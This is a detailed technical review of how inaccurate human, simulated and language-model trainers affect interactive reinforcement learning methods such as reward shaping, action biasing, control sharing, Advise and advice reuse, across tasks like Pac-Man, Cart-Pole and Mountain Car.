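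No formula turns C into a label value or a schedule for B, but a designer who knows C can simulate a trainer with that accuracy and tune the settings by experiment. In the test of label values, a value of 0 worked best in Pac-Man at 55% accuracy. That value makes action biasing identical to the baseline, which scores 0 by definition. The score of −0.33 therefore shows the damage from trusting a poor trainer too much, which a designer who knew the accuracy could have avoided. Griffith and colleagues did not test label values of 1 or 10 with this trainer, and those values might have captured some of the little information in its labels.

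If the designer does not know how accurate the trainer is, the comparison is more realistic for the other three methods, but Advise would not have the right setting either. A fair test would either tune every method for each accuracy or give none of them any information about the trainer's accuracy.

The choice of trainers also makes it harder to estimate break-even accuracy from the scores. Griffith and colleagues tested 80% accuracy only with half of the actions labelled, and 55% only with every action labelled. The table below combines these results without accounting for how often actions were labelled, so its ranges are rough.

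| Method | Break-even accuracy in Pac-Man | Break-even accuracy in Frogger |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | between 0.55 and 0.8 | about 0.55 |
| Action biasing | between 0.55 and 0.8 | below 0.55 |
| Control sharing | between 0.8 and 1 | between 0.55 and about 0.8 |
| Advise with the correct Ĉ | about 0.55 or lower | below 0.55 |

Griffith and colleagues tested no accuracy below 0.55, so the table does not show how much harm the methods do when most labels are wrong. Advise may have no break-even point if Ĉ is correct and the errors are independent. Yamagata and colleagues tested accuracies below 0.55, but did not include the other three methods.

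The simulated trainer's errors were also independent, as Advise assumes, so the comparison does not cover systematic mistakes. A reviewer of the 2013 paper pointed out that a person may also respond late, so the agent may receive praise for one action after it has taken the next. Griffith and colleagues left this problem for future work. The same reviewer wanted tests with trainers who label fewer than one action in a hundred, and another reviewer found the two games too easy.

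### Learning which method to use

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) again compared reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, but its fourth method was Q augmentation instead of Advise. Q augmentation adds the trainer's values for the actions to the agent's own Q-values.

They used the same small version of Pac-Man, along with Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, in episodes of up to 200 steps. B fell from 1 to zero over training, by the same amount after every episode. Unlike in the 2013 experiment, extra labels did not increase it. Training took 30,000 episodes in Pac-Man and 2,000 in Cart-Pole, and each simulated result was an average of 20 runs.

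The advice that Yu and colleagues describe as "right" or "wrong" is in effect a suggested action, because the action the trainer considers best gets a value of r_h and every other action gets −r_h. A random suggestion would be correct about 25% of the time in Pac-Man, which has four actions, and about 50% of the time in Cart-Pole, which has two. Accuracy of 55% is therefore far above chance in Pac-Man but barely above it in Cart-Pole.

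This may explain why their Pac-Man results differ so much from those of Griffith and colleagues. When advice came at every step and was 55% accurate, control sharing and action biasing came close to the best result, while reward shaping and Q augmentation did no better than plain Q-learning. An agent that follows a fresh suggestion at every step takes the best action 55% of the time, compared with 29% for the control-sharing agent in the calculation above. The different schedule for B may also have helped.

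Cart-Pole gives a better idea of what happens when advice is nearly worthless. With advice at every step and 50% accuracy, control sharing did not converge, and the other three methods did far worse than plain Q-learning. At 51% accuracy, reward shaping did slightly better than plain Q-learning, a surprisingly large improvement for one percentage point. Yu and colleagues used a label value of 10, so each label adds or subtracts 10, but at 51% accuracy a correct push earns an average bonus of only 0.2 and a wrong push an average penalty of 0.2. With only 20 runs, chance may account for some of the improvement.

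Yu and colleagues conclude that error-prone advice harms action biasing and control sharing much more than reward shaping and Q augmentation, because the first two act directly on the agent's choices. In the 2013 Pac-Man results, however, reward shaping did slightly worse than action biasing. This difference may be due to the task, because the loops that make reward shaping dangerous in other tasks do no harm in Cart-Pole. When Yu and colleagues raised the label value from 10 to 100 in Cart-Pole, reward shaping and Q augmentation did much worse even with few errors.

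Since no method was best in every case, Yu and colleagues let the agent learn which one to use. The agent keeps a score for each method. At the start of each episode, it picks a method at random, favouring those with higher scores, and uses it until the episode ends. It then moves all four scores towards the total reward it received from the environment, changing each in proportion to how likely that method was to have produced the same actions, so the agent also learns about methods it did not use.

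This resembles how Fernández and Veloso's robot chose among old policies. The trainer's labels do not count towards the scores, so a trainer cannot make a method look successful by approving of the agent's actions. In Pac-Man, with advice given on 10% of steps and correct 80% of the time, the combined method learned faster than any of the four alone.

Choosing among four methods that all rely on advice doesn't help if bad advice makes all four fail, as it did in Cart-Pole at 50% accuracy. Yu and colleagues also tested adding plain Q-learning as a fifth option and making the other four give wrong guidance from episode 200 onwards. The agent detected the change in its rewards and adapted. An option without advice is therefore important, although the agent still needs some episodes with the bad methods to learn that they are bad.

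Yu and colleagues also tested the methods with ten volunteers, who each trained the agent five times. Each run took between an hour and an hour and a half, and the volunteers gave most of their advice at the beginning. In Pac-Man, the combined method did best, and action biasing and control sharing generally did better than reward shaping and Q augmentation. In Cart-Pole, all four individual methods were only slightly better than plain Q-learning. The experimenters could not control the volunteers' accuracy, so these results do not show at what error rate one method overtakes another.

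In Pac-Man, the volunteers helped the agent more than the simulated trainer did. Yu and colleagues found that the simulated trainer was based on only one winning policy and rejected moves that would have won in other ways, such as approaching the ghost briefly to reach food sooner. Cederborg and colleagues had seen the same weakness in theirs. A trainer with a nominal accuracy of 100% can therefore give worse advice than a person who makes mistakes.

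Early advice also worked better than advice spread over the whole run or given late. The design favours this result because B falls throughout training, so late advice has little influence even if it is excellent.

### Later tests of some of the methods

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of all four methods. The closest ones test two or three of them.

The Deep Policy Shaping experiment by Wei and colleagues is one of these, because it compares Deep Policy Shaping with DQN-TAMER, a form of action biasing. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes DQN-TAMER as action biasing combined with a neural network that predicts the trainer's labels. Wei and colleagues varied the accuracy of the labels while keeping their frequency the same, which the 2013 experiment did for only one pair of trainers.

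Tuning changed the result for action biasing. With 60% accurate labels, DQN-TAMER was significantly worse than the baseline when averaged over random settings, but significantly better with the best of ten settings. This supports the objection that the 2013 scores partly reflect unsuitable settings. But the tuned DQN-TAMER gained less at 75% accuracy than at 60%. More accurate labels should help at least as much, so the gain at 60% may be partly luck, especially as each setting had only ten runs.

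*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) compared policy shaping, control sharing and action biasing with plain Q-learning. A simulated agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The reward was 100 for ending the task with the right number of objects in each bin, −10 for ending it with the wrong numbers, and −1 for every other action.

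The experiment fills two gaps in the 2013 comparison by including trainers who were mostly or always wrong and by making their errors systematic. The trainer labeled a randomly chosen 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the states correctly and the rest incorrectly, and was wrong about the same states every time. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tried ten trust settings for each method at every accuracy level. They left out reward shaping because it can change which policy is optimal.

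The experiment was designed mainly to test a filter that corrects labels before the agent uses them, so it is less suited to ranking the three methods. A label was worth only 1, compared with 100 for completing the task. With action biasing, a wrong label could therefore mislead the agent mostly early in training, before it had learned large differences between the Q-values. Control sharing had no such protection, and its influence hardly faded because the trust setting fell by only 0.01% per episode, leaving 99% of it after the 100 training episodes.

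More recent papers study other questions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, still cites the 2013 paper for policy shaping. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) set their simulated adviser's accuracy to 100% or 90%, but the adviser suggests actions instead of labelling the agent's actions, and the agent stores the suggestions and reuses them in similar situations.

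## Wrong action suggestions, reused advice and automated advisers

When a trainer suggests an action instead of labelling one, the agent can carry out the suggestion in place of its own choice. Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, compare this to a teacher guiding a child's hand to draw a shape. They and Cruz and colleagues call the method policy shaping, but it has no equivalent of Ĉ, and the agent does not weigh a suggestion against its own evidence. Overriding is a clearer name, because Advise is also called policy shaping and an agent using it always chooses its own actions.

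Overriding works more like control sharing. A trainer who makes suggestions with likelihood L controls a fraction L of the agent's actions, and the agent follows each suggestion no matter how much reward it expects to lose.

### When a suggestion is better than the agent's own choice

Suppose that, without advice, the agent would choose the best action in its current state with probability p. If a suggestion with accuracy C replaces that choice, the probability becomes C, so the suggestion improves the choice only if C is higher than p. At the start of learning, p is about 1/n for n actions, so even a mediocre trainer helps. As the agent learns, p rises, and a trainer whose accuracy stays the same can eventually make the agent's choices worse.

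The table-cleaning robot of Cruz and colleagues fits this pattern. It chose at random among its seven actions 10% of the time, so once fully trained it would take the best action about 91% of the time (0.9 + 0.1/7). That figure lies between the advice accuracy that gave no benefit (80%) and the one that gave almost the full benefit (95%). The close match may be partly luck, because the calculation leaves out how much harm each mistake does.

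Cruz and colleagues also varied how often the trainer gave suggestions and how often the robot obeyed them. When all suggestions were correct, the reward was above 0.5 whether the trainer gave them on 50%, 75% or 100% of steps. (Finishing the task earned 1, and each step before that lost 0.01.) When 75% were correct, the reward tended to fall slightly as suggestions became more frequent. This makes sense if suggestions override a competent robot. A fully trained robot that obeys this trainer on a quarter of its steps chooses the best action 87% of the time. If it obeys on every step, it does so only 75% of the time, whatever it has learned.

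When the suggestions had low accuracy, robots that followed only a quarter of them did much better than robots that followed all of them. Moreira and colleagues cite this study when they say that an agent may learn better alone than with inconsistent advice.

Cruz and colleagues trained 100 robots without advice, compared a few of them as trainers, and found that the best performer was not the best trainer. The task had two possible routes. One robot specialised in the shorter route and earned an average reward of 0.11 per episode, while another had explored both routes evenly and earned about −0.004. Robots advised by the explorer learned faster and collected more reward, because the specialist had learned little about states away from its usual route. The specialist's mistakes were systematic and occurred where an inexperienced robot was likely to need help. A simulated trainer that errs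 at random does not have this weakness. Bignold and colleagues suggest using random errors to simulate a trainer's accuracy and a set of rules to simulate what the trainer knows.

Poor suggestions do the least harm when they replace actions that would have been random. Moreira and colleagues had a simulated robot arm sort six objects by shape and colour using four actions. Each robot first took 1,000 actions to fill its memory with experience. These actions were random, except that a trainer chose the last 100 for robots that received advice. Over the following 300 episodes, the average total reward was 370 without advice, 607 with advice from a previously trained program and 590 with advice from a person.

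One person began by giving wrong suggestions, but the robot they advised still collected 561. Moreira and colleagues describe this as 111% more than learning alone, but they compare it with a single unadvised robot that collected 266. The gain over the average unadvised robot is 52%. Moreira and colleagues did not set or measure the accuracy of the suggestions, so the experiment does not show how inaccurate advice must be to do harm.

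### Storing a suggestion and using it again

In the experiments so far, each suggestion controlled a single action. An agent can get more out of a trainer by remembering suggestions. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, describe the following procedure, based on the policy reuse rule of Fernández and Veloso:

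1. If the trainer suggests an action, the agent carries it out and stores it together with the current state.
2. If the trainer makes no suggestion, the agent checks whether it has stored one for this state.
3. If it has, it repeats the stored action with a probability that starts at 80%. Otherwise it chooses for itself.
4. The probability of reuse falls by 5% with every step.

The last two steps matter a lot when the stored suggestion is wrong. Suppose the trainer in the corridor suggests moving left once, in cell 2, and then stays silent, while the agent would otherwise always move right. If the agent always repeats stored suggestions, it never reaches the goal. If it repeats them 80% of the time, it turns back four more times on average, and again in every later episode. If the probability also falls by 5% per step, it turns back only about 1.7 more times before it first gets past cell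 2.

Storing advice also makes a trainer's occasional mistakes persist. Suppose a trainer is 95% accurate and the agent keeps one suggestion for each state. A route through 20 states then has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong suggestion, and the agent receives that same wrong suggestion every time it takes the route. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) suggests that this risk may be why earlier methods discarded advice after using it.

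Bignold and colleagues tested two ways of using stored suggestions in Mountain Car. An agent that always followed them did worse as it accumulated more wrong ones, since repeatedly following a wrong suggestion can prevent it from learning a solution. An agent that followed them with a declining probability continued to do better than both this agent and an unassisted one.

### Reusing advice in similar states

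Cart-Pole's states are continuous and rarely recur exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues grouped the states and stored suggestions by group. They chose only three groups, using a standard statistical criterion. With so few groups, some states that need opposite pushes are bound to share one, so a suggestion that is correct for one state can be wrong when the agent reuses it in another.

They tested three simulated trainers, each over 500 episodes and five runs.

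| Frequency of suggestions | Accuracy | Result compared with learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | better, with top scores after a few episodes |
| 47.3% | 94.9% | better, and about 100 episodes faster still with stored suggestions |
| 23.7% | 47.4% | worse, with or without stored suggestions |

The first trainer chose every action, so the agent it advised never used its memory. With the least accurate trainer, agents failed to solve the task in many runs. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these failures to an accuracy of "only 23.658%", but their table lists that figure as the frequency of advice.

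The actual accuracy, 47.4%, is the same as that of the "pessimistic" trainer in Mountain Car. This is better than chance in Mountain Car, which has three actions, but slightly worse than chance in Cart-Pole, which has two.

This trainer also kept making suggestions until the end, which forced a wrong push on about one step in eight. The scores combine the direct effect of those pushes with any lasting harm to what the agent learned, so they do not show how well it would have done if the trainer had stopped. From these scores, the break-even accuracy in Cart-Pole could be anywhere between 47% and 95%, and the two trainers also differed in how often they made suggestions.

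It is also unclear how the agent used stored suggestions in this experiment, because the published pseudocode differs from the text. In the pseudocode, the agent reuses a suggestion only when it would otherwise have explored at random. A wrong suggestion would then never replace an action the agent has learned to prefer, so it would do much less harm than under the 80% rule in the text.

Liang and Cruz replaced the groups with a neural network that estimates how similar two situations are, based on the last 16 states. The agent retrieves the five closest stored suggestions from sufficiently similar situations. It combines them by majority vote if the actions are discrete, or by averaging if they are continuous, such as the strength of a push. It reuses the result only if the five suggestions agree closely enough.

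They tested this method in Cart-Pole, Inverted Pendulum (a version of Cart-Pole with continuous forces) and Ant, where a four-legged robot learns to walk. In a fourth task, they hid some of the Ant robot's speed readings from the agent. The table shows how often, on average, agents reused stored suggestions.

| Way of matching states | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant with hidden readings |
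|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same state | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same group | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Learned similarity (LSTM network) | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |

In these tasks, an agent that reuses advice only in exactly the same state rarely repeats a mistake, but it also rarely benefits from its stored advice. If it also reuses advice in similar states, both can happen much more often.

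Liang and Cruz used two simulated trainers, each of which made suggestions on half of the steps. Liang and Cruz report results for the trainer with 90% accuracy only in Ant, where they found the method about as sensitive to wrong suggestions as other ways of using advice. Following the majority of five suggestions should help against occasional mistakes, since the majority is correct 99% of the time if each suggestion is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent. But in Ant the agent averages the suggestions, so one badly wrong suggestion shifts the result by a fifth of its error. The agent also carries out every new suggestion immediately, without comparing it with anything.

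Reusing advice caused problems even when the trainer made no mistakes. In Inverted Pendulum, the method helped early in training but appeared to lower the reward later, when the agent averaged suggestions that no longer suited its situation. In Ant, allowing reuse across less similar situations sped up early learning but eventually stopped the agent from settling on a good policy.

In these experiments, suggestions are 100% accurate if they match what the simulated trainer would do, even though they could be far from the best ones. In the Ant task with hidden readings, the trainer scored only about 1,400 on its own, compared with about 3,000 for the trainer in the ordinary Ant task.

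### Suggestions with a stated uncertainty

A trainer can also tell the agent how certain the advice is. Dagenais and David (2025) tested this in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, using Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid and must avoid holes in the ice. Before learning starts, the trainer rates some cells from −2 to +2. A number u between 0 and 1 expresses the trainer's uncertainty. Each rating changes the probability of every action that leads into the rated cell.

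Dagenais and David combine the ratings with the agent's initial policy using subjective logic, a system for calculating with uncertain opinions. Their formula multiplies the odds of an action by 1/u for the highest rating and by u for the lowest, and the agent then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With u at 0.25, one top rating multiplies the odds by 4, the same as one "right" label in Advise with Ĉ at 0.8. They too call their method policy shaping, and in this case the name fits, because the agent weighs the advice against its own policy instead of obeying it.

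The grid had 12 × 12 cells, of which 20% were holes. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so the highest possible total over 10,000 episodes was 10,000. Each score is an average of 30 runs. Without advice, the agent scored 698.

| Uncertainty u | Program rates all cells | Program rates only holes and goal | Person rates 10% of cells | Person rates 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
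| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Only one score, 524, is below the baseline, and that difference was not statistically significant. Dagenais and David report that no difference from the baseline was significant once u reached 0.6. This is hard to reconcile with the score of 5,094. Every run scores between 0 and 10,000, and even with the largest spread this range allows, 5,094 would be about four standard errors above the baseline.

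The scores decline gradually, but only the advisers' stated confidence changed. The advice stayed equally good because both the program and the person, who was one of the two authors, knew the whole map. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an agent gives good advice too little weight, as when Ĉ is set too low in Advise, rather than what happens when a trainer is confident and wrong. At u = 0, the lowest rating reduces an action's probability to zero, so a mistaken warning would stop the agent from trying that action at all.

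### A sensible rule that covers too much

Advice can also be a rule that covers many states. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025), the agent describes each state by its objects and their relations, such as "on a ladder" or "to the left of a ladder". Without advice, the agent could learn a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. When Golivand and colleagues gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", it began climbing down ladders in order to climb back up.

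The agent followed stored advice with a limited probability, as in policy reuse, and Golivand and colleagues describe the advice as a soft constraint. But the method also changed the Q-values. Each time the agent followed the advice, it raised the advised action's value to exceed the value of every other action in that state by at least a small margin. The agent then used the raised value to calculate the values of the states leading to the ladder.

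A small margin can grow in this way. Suppose the agent can step off the ladder and back on in two moves, nothing else in the game gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.99. The value of going up must exceed the value of stepping off by the margin. But stepping off leads back to the ladder, so its value rises too. The values stop rising when the ladder is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50, times the margin. The advice has the same effect as a reward for every climb and creates the same kind of loop as reward shaping.

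Golivand and colleagues checked the agent's final policy against three reference rules from GPT-5, a language model. The policy satisfied all three when the agent had no advice, only the ladder rule or only reward shaping, but only two when the agent had both the ladder rule and reward shaping. The researchers say in the text that the ladder rule alone disrupted learning, but their scores fell only when it was combined with reward shaping. This measure is too coarse to settle whether the ladder rule alone did harm, because an agent could waste a lot of time on ladders and still satisfy all three reference rules.

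Advice for specific situations worked better. In a harder version of the game with a monkey, the agent satisfied one of four reference rules whether it had the ladder rule, reward shaping, both or neither. When it could instead ask an expert about up to three states where it was most uncertain, it satisfied three of the four. It satisfied all four when the expert also named the conditions that made the advice correct. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the expert advised moving up because oxygen was low, so the agent could reuse the advice whenever oxygen was low and ignore it otherwise.

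### Language models as trainers

A language model can suggest actions at any time without getting tired, but it may make the same mistake every time. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) used the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 as trainers. Agents had to reach a given object in two BabyAI tasks, set in a simple grid world. The results are averages over 20 runs of 60 episodes.

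In both tasks, agents that asked for a suggestion at almost every step did significantly worse than agents that never asked. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to the model's mistakes overriding a policy that was improving. All agents also started with some prior training, so by the comparison of C and p above, the suggestions had to be fairly accurate to help.

Their own method lets the agent ask only when it expects the answer to be worth asking for. In the simpler task, this reduced the number of questions from about 3,400 to 75 with the smaller model and 82 with the larger one. The average return was above the no-advice baseline by 0.029 and 0.030 respectively. The method had no measurable effect in the other task. The agent also did no better than one that asked the same number of questions early on, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking rarely rather than from choosing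 the right moments.

Shihab and colleagues note that repeating a question with the same prompt tends to reproduce the same error. Following the majority of five answers would therefore help much less than it would with a trainer whose mistakes are independent.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) instead had a language model write a program once, and the program suggested actions throughout training. The agent followed the program's suggestion with probability ε/2, took a random action with probability ε/2 and otherwise chose for itself. Because ε fell during training, the agent followed the program less often over time.

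Kadkol and Wong tested the effect of bad advice by damaging a program that solved a task perfectly. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The program divided this task into eight skills, and they replaced one or two of these with random actions, so that the program might wander about instead of heading for the key. They report that agents still learned considerably faster with advice from the damaged programs than without advice.

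Two features of the method help explain this. First, the agent followed the program only in place of random exploration, so a damaged skill was no worse than what it replaced, while the intact skills still helped. Second, in the test with damaged skills, Kadkol and Wong used the program's behaviour to estimate how promising each situation was and gave every action in that situation the same initial value, so the program did not directly determine which actions the agent initially preferred. In a simpler version, they trained the agent on the program's actions before it started learning for itself, and found that it tended to copy the mistakes and then had to unlearn them.

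In *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a robot learns by imitating a language model. Whenever the model rejects one of the robot's actions, the model's correction replaces it.

Random actions are also a mild form of bad advice, because an agent that follows them will sometimes find the key by chance. Some of the programs that the language model wrote for Kadkol and Wong made the agent walk in circles or alternate between two actions, and the agent may never find the key while following one of these.

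## What happened with real trainers

Few studies have measured how accurate a person's advice is, which requires the experimenter to know the right answer for every action the person comments on. Most tests with people instead show whether the agent learned faster.

### How accurate people's advice is

Bignold and colleagues measured how accurate people's advice was in Mountain Car, where a simple rule gives the best action. They recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning. Ten labelled the agent's actions and ten suggested actions. The students heard the rule before they started, and then had half a second at each step to press a key. Suggestions were 94.87% accurate, but labels were only 48.47% accurate. Bignold and colleagues later gave these accuracies to their "realistic" simulated trainers. The students who made suggestions did so on 47% of steps, while the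 others labelled 27%.

Both groups had heard the same explanation, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap. Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused it. In the corridor, a trainer might approve of the move right from cell 1, but if the agent has already moved left from cell 2 by then, it records the approval for that move instead, which is the mistake used as the example in earlier sections. A late suggestion does less harm in Mountain Car because the best action usually stays the same for many steps. The errors are consistent with this. Suggestions were least accurate in states where the best action changes, whereas the accuracy of labels varied widely without an obvious pattern.

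The figure of 48% is hard to interpret because the accuracy expected by chance is not exactly 50% here. An untrained agent in Mountain Car chooses almost at random among three actions, of which one is best. If a trainer judges every action correctly but every label arrives one step late, the labels are unrelated to the actions they apply to, yet 56% of them are correct by coincidence. The students' tendency to approve lowers the accuracy expected by chance. On average, 66% of their labels were approvals, and a trainer who approved of 66% of a random agent's actions without looking would be correct 45% of the time. By this rough calculation, the students did slightly better than chance.

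The sample was also small. Bignold and colleagues report that participants gave advice on 9.15 steps on average, and that those who suggested actions advised on more than twice as many steps as those who labelled actions. This implies that the ten labellers gave only about 60 labels in total, too few to tell whether they were slightly better or worse than chance.

Other studies have found the same tendency to praise. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked 14 people to press one key for praise and another for criticism while they watched recordings of a robot moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed failures, but participants gave an average of 1.7 positive labels for every negative one when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one. The difference between the faces was not statistically significant. These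 ratios don't show how many labels were wrong, because a failed attempt can contain good moves and Eggers and colleagues did not check the labels move by move.

People seem to judge more accurately when they compare whole attempts than when they react to single steps. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a study in which ten people with experience of reinforcement learning chose the better of two simulated robot behaviours, with instructions on what to look for and how to break ties. Their choices were wrong 12.8% of the time with a conventional interface and 10.8% with one for exploring and comparing groups of behaviours, compared with 50% for random choices. But these comparisons defined the reward, so the study does not show how errors at this rate would affect an agent that already gets a reward from its environment.

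### Two trainers and eight methods

Knox and Stone did not measure their trainers' error rates in the 2010 comparison that introduced action biasing and control sharing. They had models of feedback from 19 people who had trained agents in Mountain Car, and they ranked the models by how much reward an agent earned when it simply followed each one. They chose the best model and one near the middle of the ranking, and used each to advise a SARSA agent in eight ways.

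The researchers ran each experiment for 500 episodes and repeated it at least 30 times. For methods with an adjustable setting, they tried four to six values and reported the best result. The table compares each method's total reward with that of an agent learning alone. It uses results from low starting Q-values for the eight methods and high ones for the agent learning alone, because those values generally worked best for each.

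| Method | What the agent does with the model of the trainer | Total reward compared with learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | adds its predictions to the Q-values when choosing | highest of the eight with both trainers |
| Control sharing | lets it choose the action with a falling probability | second highest with both |
| Reward shaping | adds its predictions to the reward, with a falling weight | higher with both |
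| Q augmentation | adds its predictions to the Q-values when choosing and when learning | higher with both |
| Initial Q-values | starts with Q-values that match its predictions | no consistent gain |
| Potential | derives a potential from it and changes the reward accordingly | little effect |
| Extra action | adds "do what the trainer prefers" to the list of actions | clearly higher with the best trainer, poor with the middle one |
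| Extra input | uses its prediction as an additional input for estimating Q-values | lower with both |

Only the extra action method's results depended strongly on which trainer the agent had. This may be because the agent can choose the extra action throughout training, whereas the trainer's influence fades in action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping. With the best trainer, only action biasing and control sharing earned more over the whole run than following the model without any further learning. The other six methods earned less.

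The two trainers represent only the upper half of the ranking, so the experiment does not show how a poor trainer would have affected each method. The ranking also does not measure error rate, because a model that makes many harmless mistakes can earn more reward than one that makes a few serious ones.

In 2012, Knox and Stone retested four of the methods: action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation. They reused the two trainers' sessions for Mountain Car and added Cart-Pole, with a model that one of the authors had trained. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both the agent learning alone and the trainer's model alone, over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully in both tasks. Q augmentation did so only in Cart-Pole, where it performed significantly worse than the other two. Reward shaping made no significant difference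 in Cart-Pole, even at the best influence weight they tried.

A designer who trains an agent once cannot try a range of weights first. Knox and Stone therefore also compared how each method performed at its worst weight, how wide the range of helpful weights was, and whether the same weights worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with neither clearly better than the other, and reward shaping did worst.

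In these tests the trainer had finished before the agent began to learn from the environment's reward. Knox and Stone also tried two of the methods, action biasing and control sharing, with live training, in which one of them gave feedback for 8 to 16 episodes while the agent learned. Three runs per condition were too few for statistical significance, but both methods did better than learning alone in both tasks. Even the condition closest to that baseline, control sharing in Cart-Pole with training from episode 25, earned almost twice as much reward as learning alone.

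### Why control sharing did well with people

Control sharing was among the best methods in both of these studies, but did worst in the 2013 simulation by Griffith and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The trainers were competent, and even the middle-ranked model could drive the car up the hill by itself. Accuracy also mattered in the simulation, where control sharing beat the baseline in both games with flawless labels but not with labels that were 55% accurate.

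Knox and Stone's agents also followed a model fitted to all of the trainer's feedback, which balanced each signal against others from similar situations. The agents in the simulation stored labels separately for every state. A model can correct a good trainer's occasional mistakes, as can taking the majority of repeated labels, but neither can correct a trainer's misconception.

The trainer's influence also faded faster than in the simulation, where frequent labels kept renewing it. In the 2010 study, the probability of following the model fell by 2% per episode, so it reached 50% after about 34 episodes and 10% after 114. It averaged 10% over the 500 episodes.

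Finally, mistakes have worse consequences in some tasks than in others. A wrong push in Mountain Car usually wastes a few steps, while one bad move in Pac-Man or Frogger can lose 500 points.

The data isolate only the effect of accuracy, because no experiment kept the trainer the same while changing the model, the fading or the task. Two results suggest that fading matters less than accuracy. In live training, Knox and Stone let the trainer's influence grow with new feedback, somewhat as in the simulation, and control sharing still did well. In the Cart-Pole simulation by Yu and colleagues, control sharing did not converge with 50% accurate advice, even though the trainer's influence faded after every episode. Both results are weak evidence, because the live trainer was an expert who stopped after a few episodes, and the simulated one gave suggestions instead of labels.

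### People and a simulated trainer in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues ran the main test of Advise with people in 2015, using 26 volunteers to label moves in Pac-Man. The volunteers first played the game for five minutes and practised labelling. They then watched recorded games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move to give them time to judge it, which removed much of the time pressure that the students in Mountain Car had faced, and probably most of the late labels.

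Every trainer, including a simulated one, labelled the same recorded moves. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games with each set of labels, using Advise with Ĉ set to 0.7. The scores are averages over those games, so they reflect how quickly the agent learned. The agent eventually found an optimal policy on these boards with or without advice.

| Trainer | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
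| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

People given no instructions about silence improved the score by 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second, while the simulated trainer improved it by 18 on each. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated trainer to do better, and think it did worse because it rejected every winning route except its own, while people approved of several. The simulated trainer also stayed silent about moves it had not encountered while learning its own route, so the difference may partly reflect which moves each trainer labelled.

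This result complicates the idea of an error rate, because the rate depends on which actions count as correct. Suppose two of the four moves in some state lead to a win, and a person approves of both and rejects the other two. The person is right about only three of the four moves, or 75%, if the experimenter measures accuracy against a single winning policy. The simulated trainer, which approves only that policy's move, scores 100%. If every move that can lead to a win counts as correct, the person scores 100% and the simulated trainer 75%. Griffith and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every state a single best action. In tasks with several good actions, an accuracy figure means little unless the experimenter also reports which ones counted as correct.

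Some errors also do more harm than others, but an error rate counts them all the same. The agent can still win if the trainer rejects one of two winning moves, but it may lose the game if the trainer rejects the only move that escapes the ghost.

A simulated trainer can give better advice than people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated an agent's attempts at a task, and agents trained on their ratings did slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. The participants often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar rewards. The simulated ratings followed the task's own reward, so they did not favour one successful route over another that earned just as much, which was the weakness that had let people outperform the simulated trainer in Pac-Man.

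The instructions people received also affected how useful their labels were. The volunteers labelled about 70% of moves on average. Cederborg and colleagues told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and that they should press the "correct" key only when they were sure a move was the best one. With these instructions, the score on the second board fell from 413 to 371, which is no better than with the simulated trainer. Telling the other half that silence meant disapproval made little difference.

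Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent interpreted silence. It learned faster when it treated silence as approval, even when its labels came from people who had been told that silence meant disapproval. This may be due more to the recordings than to how people use silence. The recorded play was better than random play, and the agent did better with every recorded move labeled "right" than with every one labeled "wrong".

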